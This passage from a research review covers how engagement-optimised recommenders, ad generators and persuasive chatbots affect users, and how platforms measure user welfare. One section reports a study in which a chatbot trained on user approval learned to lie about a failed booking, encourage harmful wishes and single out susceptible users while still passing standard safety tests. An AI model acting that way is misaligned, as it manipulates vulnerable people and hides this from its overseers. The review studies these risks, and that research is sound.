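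Over the following weeks, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases vanished, both on the home screen and in the rest of the app. In an appendix, Holtz and colleagues conclude that short exposure to personalised recommendations doesn't seem to change what people seek out in the long run. The stronger recommender had little detectable effect on later habits, though it had a large effect on behaviour while it was running. This is some evidence against a preference shift, but two weeks of exposure to ten fixed suggestions is a mild treatment. Spotify also removed the shelf after the experiment. In late May it brought back the personalised version for everyone, which would have made any remaining difference between the groups harder to see.

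## Systems that write the content they show

A conventional recommender can choose only from existing items. If no video would keep a particular viewer awake at two in the morning, the system can't show him one. A system that also generates content can search among all the messages it could write and tailor each one to a single person.

Producing more candidates to choose from brings diminishing returns. Suppose the engagement that different candidates would get from a user follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 12 candidates will be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of the 1,700 posts that X gathers for a feed about 3.4, and the best of a million only 4.9. But training a generator can shift the whole curve upward, so that an ordinary draft becomes as engaging as only rare drafts were before. A recommender can shift the curve for the content it selects from only indirectly,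 by rewarding creators for making what it promotes.

Generators also face a harder learning problem. A ranker can learn from thousands of people's reactions to a video before showing it to the next person. A new message written for one user has no such record, so the system must rely on a model to predict the user's reaction. It may choose messages that the model overrates, as the greedy oracle probably did with search results.

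### Generated content on live platforms

The best evidence of how a stronger generator affects real users comes from Facebook advertising. Meta's Text Generation tool rewrites advertisers' copy, and the advertisers pick which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compares two generators built on the same small language model. The weaker one was trained to imitate curated advertisements. To build the stronger one, Meta took pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained a separate model to predict which had got more clicks. Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write text that this model scored highly.

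For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two ad-text generators. The stronger one raised the click rate by 6.7%, far more than a typical feed update does, though the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.03). Advertisers who had it also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Facebook favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from. The generator learned what attracted clicks on average and did not tailor its text to individuals.

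Feeds made entirely of generated video have had mixed results. Meta launched one, Vibes, in September 2025 and, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*, later tested a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Kumari (2026) reports in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* that Meta said engagement had grown but gave no usage figures. OpenAI shut down its rival, Sora, in March 2026 because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*.

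Generated videos also appear in ordinary feeds. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that the video-software company Kapwing classed 59% of 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. New accounts have no history, so the figure may not apply to established users. The count also doesn't measure whether these videos made people watch more. On Vibes, people make and share videos with Meta's tools, so generation has mostly added to the stock of content rather than producing content for each viewer.

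### Training a chatbot on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a chatbot might learn if a company trained it on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down. Companies train recommenders similarly, by repeatedly deploying and retraining them or by using simulated users.

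| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
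| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in these tests, where every user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues then ran the therapy conversations with a mixed population, in which most users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It also did this when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

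An invented example shows why a company might not notice. Suppose encouragement wins approval from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others, while honest advice wins approval from 30% and 70% respectively. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone honest advice gets 69.2% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest honest advice gets 70.4%. The company would see approval rise by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like an ordinary modest improvement.

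Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking task, it stopped lying about the failed booking and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same on these tests as before training.

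All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns, so it did not require a long planning horizon. Exploratory training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not make the harm significantly worse, though better long-horizon methods might change that.

The experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice task was unrealistic, so the results don't show how many people would reward harmful replies. The results do make it plausible that a system trained on approval would find such people if they existed and showed signs of it. A recommender usually has a person's clicks rather than their own words, but it may have years of clicks.

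Flattery in real chatbots is limited evidence about the effects of optimising for users' approval, because the chatbots may have learned to flatter in other ways. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for wellbeing, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign of what optimising for short-term approval can do. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces flattery through every stage of training in fully open models and finds that it arises mainly before training on preferences, when models learn from general text and curated examples.

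### Varying the persuader's capability

In experiments with human subjects, researchers have varied the capability of AI persuaders far more systematically than that of recommenders. In the largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version tested moved opinion 9.4 points further than the control condition did.

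| Change to the persuader | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training, with later training held constant | +1.83 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | +3.50 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most, in open models | +2.32 |
| The same method in commercial models | +0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
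| Using information about the individual | +0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave all the models the same later training. Among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways, the gain from a tenfold increase in size was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Later training could matter more than size. With the reply-selection method, a small model that could run on a laptop matched or beat the older GPT-4o.

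The models' persuasiveness came mostly from the number of checkable claims they made, with each extra claim associated with a further 0.3 points. But when told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o got only 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive settings raised the average effect to 15.9 points, but 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product, since telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

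A model that gives people more relevant facts seems to respect their capacity for reflection, because relevant facts are reasons. A model that floods them with claims they can't check respects it much less. A persuasion score doesn't distinguish between the two, which complicates any judgment about manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tries to separate them by measuring both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes beliefs and behaviour.

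### Newer models

Later experiments confirm that language models persuade people, but the results are less clear about why. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Conversations with four of the models raised support for a proposed immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In a second experiment, the effect on views about the minimum wage ranged from 10.7 points for Grok 4 to 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

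Chen and colleagues attribute the models' success to recent gains in general capability, but their design doesn't isolate capability, because the models came from different developers and the two experiments assigned positions differently. They also found no overall benefit from the instruction to use facts, even though they copied its wording from the *Science* study. The instruction helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between general capability and success in persuading people on nine controversial topics, but a correlation across models can't separate capability from differences in training either.

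Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on the length and speed of its replies. The experiments used models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first experiment, elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since been coached.

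Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. By the neutral-menu standard, the donation result is a change in behaviour without a detectable shift in preferences.

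### From a conversation to a feed

These results apply only partly to recommenders. The researchers told the models which opinion to promote, whereas a feed that maximises engagement isn't given an opinion to promote. The *Science* study suggests that training a system to persuade can make it more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether a system trained to hold attention would learn to persuade.

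Feeds also differ in format from the study, in which a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and a conversation with it by about 9. Posts in a feed are often much shorter, and users can scroll past them, whereas the participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. If persuasion depends on making many claims, a generator has little room to use its main advantage in a feed of short videos.

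On the other hand, a feed can show people persuasive messages repeatedly. In the *Science* study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If effects faded at that rate and otherwise added up, the combined effect of one message a month would level off at about 1.7 times that of a single message, and the combined effect of one a day at about 33 times. A six-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale cannot grow 33-fold, so repeated messages must lose force at some point, but nobody has measured when.

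Personalisation may also matter more in a feed than it did in these debates. It helps only as far as people differ in what they respond to, and the small gain in the *Science* study suggests that political arguments work much the same way on most people. Tastes in entertainment vary far more, which is why Netflix gains so much from matching titles to viewers. The evidence on persuasion is mixed, however. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier research in which models surpassed human persuaders when optimising personalisation.

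A trial of AI companionship more closely resembles repeated use of a feed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of one language model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. The researchers detected no benefit to people's psychological or social health from four weeks of use.

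Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth. A company that tuned its chatbot to users' immediate ratings would therefore end up near the level of warmth that made people most attached, even without aiming for attachment. Comparing only the coldest and warmest of the five versions could not have revealed the peak. Kirk and colleagues varied a personality trait rather than capability, but they showed that researchers can set the strength of an AI system in steps and follow its effects on people for weeks.

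## How far engagement departs from what is good for users

Experiments can show that a feed changed what people did or thought, but judging whether the change was good for them requires a measure of welfare. Researchers use several measures, which often give conflicting results.

### One hour, five measures

Suppose a man opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch for twenty minutes, and puts his phone down at midnight.

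| Measure | What it captures | Result for this hour |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | What he did | 60 minutes, 85 videos, 7 likes |
| Stated preference | What he says he wants to see | More videos like 50 of the 85 |
| Regret | His later judgment of the session | Wishes he had stopped at 11:20 |
| Reported wellbeing | How his life is going in general | 7 out of 10, the same as last week |
| Willingness to pay | What having the app is worth to him | Would want $50 to give it up for a month |

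All five can be accurate at once. Perhaps the first twenty minutes were worth 60 cents to him and the other forty cost him 20 cents in lost sleep. The hour was then worth 40 cents, so he is right to want the app, but he would have been better off with one that didn't keep him past 11:20. The $50 reflects the value of the whole service, while his regret concerns only the last forty minutes. His wellbeing score hardly reflects either, because one evening's viewing is a small part of his life.

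In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared several such measures in one experiment. They trained one recommender to predict which news articles a person actually wanted to read, and another to predict which the person would ideally want to read. Each of 6,488 participants reacted to 42 posts and then received a recommendation for one of ten new articles. For 2,504 participants, the two recommenders would have picked different articles.

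| Outcome | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

The first recommender is closer to an engagement-driven feed, and people clicked on and enjoyed its choices more. The second did better on the more reflective questions. It was more likely to suggest personal finance tips and less likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks enjoyment is a large part of welfare could reasonably prefer the first. Participants may also have felt finance tips were the respectable answer both when asked what they would ideally read and when asked what made them better off.

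### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service with a ranked feed than a chronological one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people also preferred the posts the ranking chose. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

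The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, but also slightly happier, by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, since a company that tests for retention should favour posts that leave users in a good mood. Among political tweets, the algorithm amplified anger far more than any other emotion. The political tweets it chose also made readers feel worse about the other side and a little better about their own.

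For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but its political tweets 0.18 lower. So engagement wasn't a bad guide to what people said they wanted in general, except on politics, where the algorithm seems to have selected posts that people reacted to but would rather not have seen.

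The ratings are weaker evidence about welfare. People may give a tweet a low rating because an opponent wrote it, even if reading it would do them good. The participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone using Twitter can scroll past most of them. As in the later X experiment, the chronological feed partly reflected the algorithm's past influence on whom people followed.

### Values and angry replies

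In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's deeper values. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed. They then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

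The researchers compared the rankings of values using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). People's values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their outlook. Their values correlated at −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. The algorithm favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Participants in both parties thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

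Replies may explain the mismatch. People tended to like and repost posts that expressed values they shared, but the posts they replied to matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. In 2023 X's ranking gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like, so arguing with offensive posts could lead X to show people more of them, as in the anger feed.

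This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They say future work must test the mechanism causally. Values are also an indirect guide to what people want from a feed, since a nurse who cares deeply about others may go on X to read about football.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported part of the explanation. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier wrote that the model predicting replies had contributed most to "ragebait", and that in July 2026 X had changed the ranking to give far more weight to replies to friends' posts. Bier said ragebait had fallen sharply, though Engadget's writer had not noticed a drop. X changed the objective to narrow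 the gap between the feed and what users wanted. Under the old weights, a model that predicted angry replies more accurately would probably have widened that gap.

### Habit and self-control

People may also use a service more than they want to, even if they like what it shows them. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tried to measure this excess. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers defined addiction by habit formation, where use today increases use later, and a self-control problem, where people plan to use something less and then fail to.

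To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others. To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another group set daily limits on their own use. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set one, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This suggests a self-control problem, because people who can easily stop have little reason to pay for an app that locks them out.

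Allcott and colleagues used these results to model how people choose their screen time. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A company that judges its feed by total time would count all of this excess use as a success.

The excess use costs an estimated $4.62 per person over three weeks, a modest amount that works out to roughly 28 cents for each unwanted hour. Across 254 million American users, that is about $20 billion a year. But Allcott and colleagues also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it, so people can use a service too much and still be much better off with it than without it.

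The experiment measured excess use of whole apps, including use prompted by notifications, autoplay and messages from friends, so it doesn't show how much of that excess the ranking algorithm causes. It also predates the spread of short-video feeds to most platforms. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the tool's effect.

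### Small average effects on wellbeing

People who stop using a platform altogether tend to feel slightly better. Allcott et al. (2025) ran two large experiments before the 2020 US election, in which some people gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who stayed off Facebook and by 0.041 among those who stayed off Instagram. The Facebook effect would move the median person past about 2% of other people. According to Reason (2025), the Instagram effect is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

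In the screen-time experiment, the group paid to cut back reported a gain in wellbeing of 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and the researchers found no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Changing only the algorithm might affect wellbeing less than leaving a platform, and Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on wellbeing when people switched X's algorithm on or off.

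These averages can hide larger effects on some groups. Exploratory results from the deactivation experiments suggest that people over 35 account for most of the Facebook effect, and women under 25 for most of the Instagram effect. The experiments also lasted only weeks, and participants' friends stayed on the platforms, so leaving may have taken away some of their social life as well as the feed.

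The evidence on younger people is mixed too. Earlier research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006. But those students were adults, and Facebook was a very different service then. Several recent studies find that restricting phones in schools can improve pupils' wellbeing or academic performance, but they don't isolate the effect of feeds, since phones can distract pupils in other ways. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song think that adolescents may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, but also that they may gain more from social media, particularly if they have few people like themselves nearby. They consider it unclear whether no use would be better for adolescents than unregulated use.

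Adolescents' welfare is also harder to measure. Adults' demand for time limits suggests how much they want to use an app in the long run, but a fourteen-year-old may not have settled views about that. Teenagers who show little interest in limits may be content with their use, or may not have thought about it.

### Paying for everyone to leave

The large sums people demand to give up a platform may overstate how much it benefits them. A student who quits Instagram while other students stay loses the app and is also left out of what the others do there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues separated these two losses in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

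First they found the smallest payment each student would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Then they asked each student about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. They told the students that their answers could determine real payments, and that the larger plan would go ahead if two thirds of students at the university signed up.

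| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount students would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

In the researchers' framework, u(1) is the value of using the platform while others use it, and u(0) is the value of staying off while others use it. Both are measured against a world without the platform, which has a value of zero. For TikTok:

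u(1) − u(0) = $55

u(1) = −$24

so u(0) = −$79

The average student is therefore $24 worse off because TikTok exists, but would be $79 worse off if everyone else used it and they didn't. For Instagram, the losses are $6 and $53. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they kept using a platform they would rather live without, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

To check whether some students simply disliked technology companies or resented other people's phone use, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps and found that students wanted those to exist. But only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app may like it less than others do. Participants also thought, on average, that the Instagram plan had only about a 45% chance of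 going ahead.

If the result holds more widely, even willingness to pay can be a poor measure of what is good for users. A better recommender that made TikTok more popular on campus could increase both the time students spend on it and the payment each would want for leaving, while making them worse off as a group. This could happen even if their tastes stayed the same and none of them had trouble putting the app down.

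### Hiding toxic posts

Mark Zuckerberg observed in a 2018 note that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of what a platform allows, even when users say afterwards that they didn't like the posts. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) cites the note.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide rude or hostile posts and comments from a random group of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks in 2022. The extension removed about 7% of what they would have seen. They spent 9% less time on Facebook, saw 27% fewer advertisements there, and spent more time on other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts on Facebook and Twitter also became less toxic.

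Lower engagement doesn't show whether users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts later. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that the hateful post made them worse off. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and people found a post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. This is only weak evidence that people click on posts that make them worse off, and the abstract that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026 no longer mentions welfare.

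The effect on engagement may also depend on the platform. *Filtering Offensive Content* reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in which making offensive content less visible did not change how users behaved. Each trial had 100,000 users and, if it split them evenly, could have detected an effect about a third as large as the overall fall in engagement in the browser experiment.

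A newer experiment suggests that removing toxic posts may worsen users' mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect, so the loss of toxic posts in particular was probably the cause.

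The researchers think people lost touch with what those around them were arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, although this estimate comes from only one of the experiment's two waves. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from big creators or organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less.

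The effect is surprisingly large, which calls for some caution. Losing a small share of posts appeared to harm people more than twice as much as leaving Facebook altogether before the 2020 election helped them. But if other researchers replicate the result, engagement was a better guide to mental health in this case than people's dislike of individual posts.

### Whether better algorithms widen the gap

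Andrew Myers writes in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an article about the study of X users' values, that as the algorithm gets better at reading behaviour, it drifts further from what people care about. Epstein and colleagues did not test this in the study, because they had no weaker version of X's algorithm for comparison.

The claim can be true in one sense and false in another, as a simple model shows. Suppose a recommender picks the post with the highest predicted engagement out of 1,700, which will be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average prediction. Let r be the correlation between predicted and actual engagement, and ρ the correlation between actual engagement and value to the user. If all three quantities follow bell curves, and the predictions contain no information about value beyond what engagement provides, then on average:

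engagement of the chosen post = 3.4r

value of the chosen post = 3.4rρ

The table uses ρ = 0.2, so engagement is a poor but not useless guide to value. The figures are in standard deviations above the average post.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value to the user | Value if it predicted value equally well | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (r = 0.3) | 1.02 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Strong (r = 0.6) | 2.04 | 0.41 | 2.04 | 1.63 |

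The stronger recommender doubles the value the user gets, but it also doubles the gap between that value and what a system optimized for value could have provided. If ρ were −0.2, the stronger recommender would double the harm instead. Whether a better algorithm helps or hurts therefore depends mainly on the sign of ρ, which may differ between kinds of content.

The evidence suggests that ρ is often positive. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, both personalised recommenders beat a random choice of article on every measure, including whether people felt better off. Netflix's improved recommender raised both viewing and the number of positive ratings. Political posts on Twitter may be an exception, since the algorithm chose ones that people wanted less. The correlation could also weaken or reverse as optimisation gets stronger. In the two-selves model, for example, more gripping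 content helps the user up to a point and then harms her.

Judging by reported wellbeing whether an upgraded algorithm is good for users would take a very large experiment. Suppose the upgrade changed wellbeing by a tenth as much as leaving Facebook did, or 0.006 standard deviations. By the rule that companies use to plan A/B tests, detecting the change would take about 440,000 people per group, all of whom would have to answer a survey. Questions about particular sessions should be more sensitive, and so should people's choices about their future use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song distinguish features that make people want to allow themselves more time later from features that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds of feature raise engagement today, and the researchers call for more work on telling them apart.

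## Optimising for surveys, retention and other substitutes for engagement

If engagement is the wrong objective, a company could help its users by optimising the same technology for a better one, and a more capable recommender should then help them more. The obvious alternative is to ask people what they think of the items they are shown. Few people would tolerate being surveyed after every video, so the system has to predict most of their answers.

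### Ranking by predicted survey answers

Platforms get round this by surveying a small sample of users and predicting how everyone else would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in how likely people are to respond, then converts each answer to a yes or a no. A small model learns to predict the answer from information available for every video, including the main ranker's predictions of what the user will do. In the simplest version, the prediction is another weighted term in a ranking score like X's. A high predicted probability of a favourable answer gives a video a modest boost, and a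 low one moves it down.

Survey answers are extremely scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that viewers respond to fewer than 2% of these questions. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. In ordinary training, clicks and watch time would far outweigh the survey data, so the researchers gave the survey its own set of parameters and used its predictions to adjust the main model. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so the answers provide little information about videos that people skip immediately.

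*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube also predicts survey answers for all its users and ranks videos partly by those predictions. The paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. Netflix weighs ratings as well as viewing, though its ratings come only from people who choose to give them.

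One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. The earlier model of a recommender choosing among 1,700 posts suggests that even predictions this weak are useful. Choosing the post with the best predicted answer would raise the actual answer by 3.4 × 0.2, or 0.68 standard deviations. If answers have a correlation of s with value to the user, the gain in value is 0.68s. The strong engagement recommender in that model achieved a gain of 0.41, so the survey recommender does better when s is above 0.6. If the correlation between predicted and actual answers doubled to 0.4, the survey recommender would do better whenever s was above 0.3. In this model, a more capable survey recommender serves users better, provided that people's answers are a reasonable guide to what is good for them.

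The wording of a survey question affects how informative the answers are. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 when asked whether a post was worth their time, because that is a low standard. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three other favourable options in between. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

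### What survey-based ranking has achieved

Facebook used to identify videos that matched a user's interests with a rule of thumb, and users agreed with it only 48.3% of the time. They agreed with the newer model, which was trained on surveys, 63.2% of the time. In a test of the model on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

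This result supports the claim that predicting a better objective more accurately helps users, but the evidence is partly circular. Meta trained the model on survey answers and then judged it by survey ratings, so the higher ratings mainly show that the system achieved its objective. Meta also added the survey prediction to a ranking formula that still rewarded engagement, which may be why engagement did not fall.

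There is more sign of a conflict on Instagram. *CLEAR* (2026) compares Reels recommendations that matched users' declared interests with other recommendations to the same group of users. People liked 11.55% of the matched videos and 9.90% of the others. Through the controls for seeing more or less of something, they gave the matched videos 6.4 positive responses for each negative one, compared with about 3 for the others. Yet they spent 10% less time on each matched video and were more likely to skip it within three seconds. A ranker rewarded for watch time alone might therefore show people less of what they had asked for. But the comparison was not randomised, so the matched videos may have differed in other ways, such as length.

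### Retention as a target

Many companies prefer to optimise retention, which is whether people come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) says this is because sustained use typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions.

Retention can reveal harm that short tests miss. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook stopped applying some of its ranking penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content to a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

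Companies typically A/B test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which is too short to select for slow changes in users' tastes. But many also judge their teams over six to twelve months, by comparing users who received all the new features with a group that received none. Selection on those longer comparisons could favour systems that change users' tastes gradually.

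Some survey questions help predict retention better than others. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return to see more posts like the one they had just been shown, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. A model that used only behaviour and background information correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78% of the time, and adding the answer raised this to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth the person's time, or matched their interests, did not significantly improve the predictions.

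In a 14-day test, ranking partly by the predicted answer to a survey question raised sessions per user by 0.03% and cut "not interested" responses by 2.6%, so the change seems to have removed some videos that people disliked. But Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users. Based on their comparison of questions, a company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted return visits would drop "Was this video worth your time?", although that question is closer to what we usually mean by user welfare.

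People may return to an app because they value it, out of habit, or because everyone they know is there, like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. In the two-selves model, a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session, but the model leaves out habit. Platforms that optimise for retention also have little reason to abandon engagement ranking, since platforms at the workshop reported that users kept on chronological feeds, sometimes for years, came back less often.

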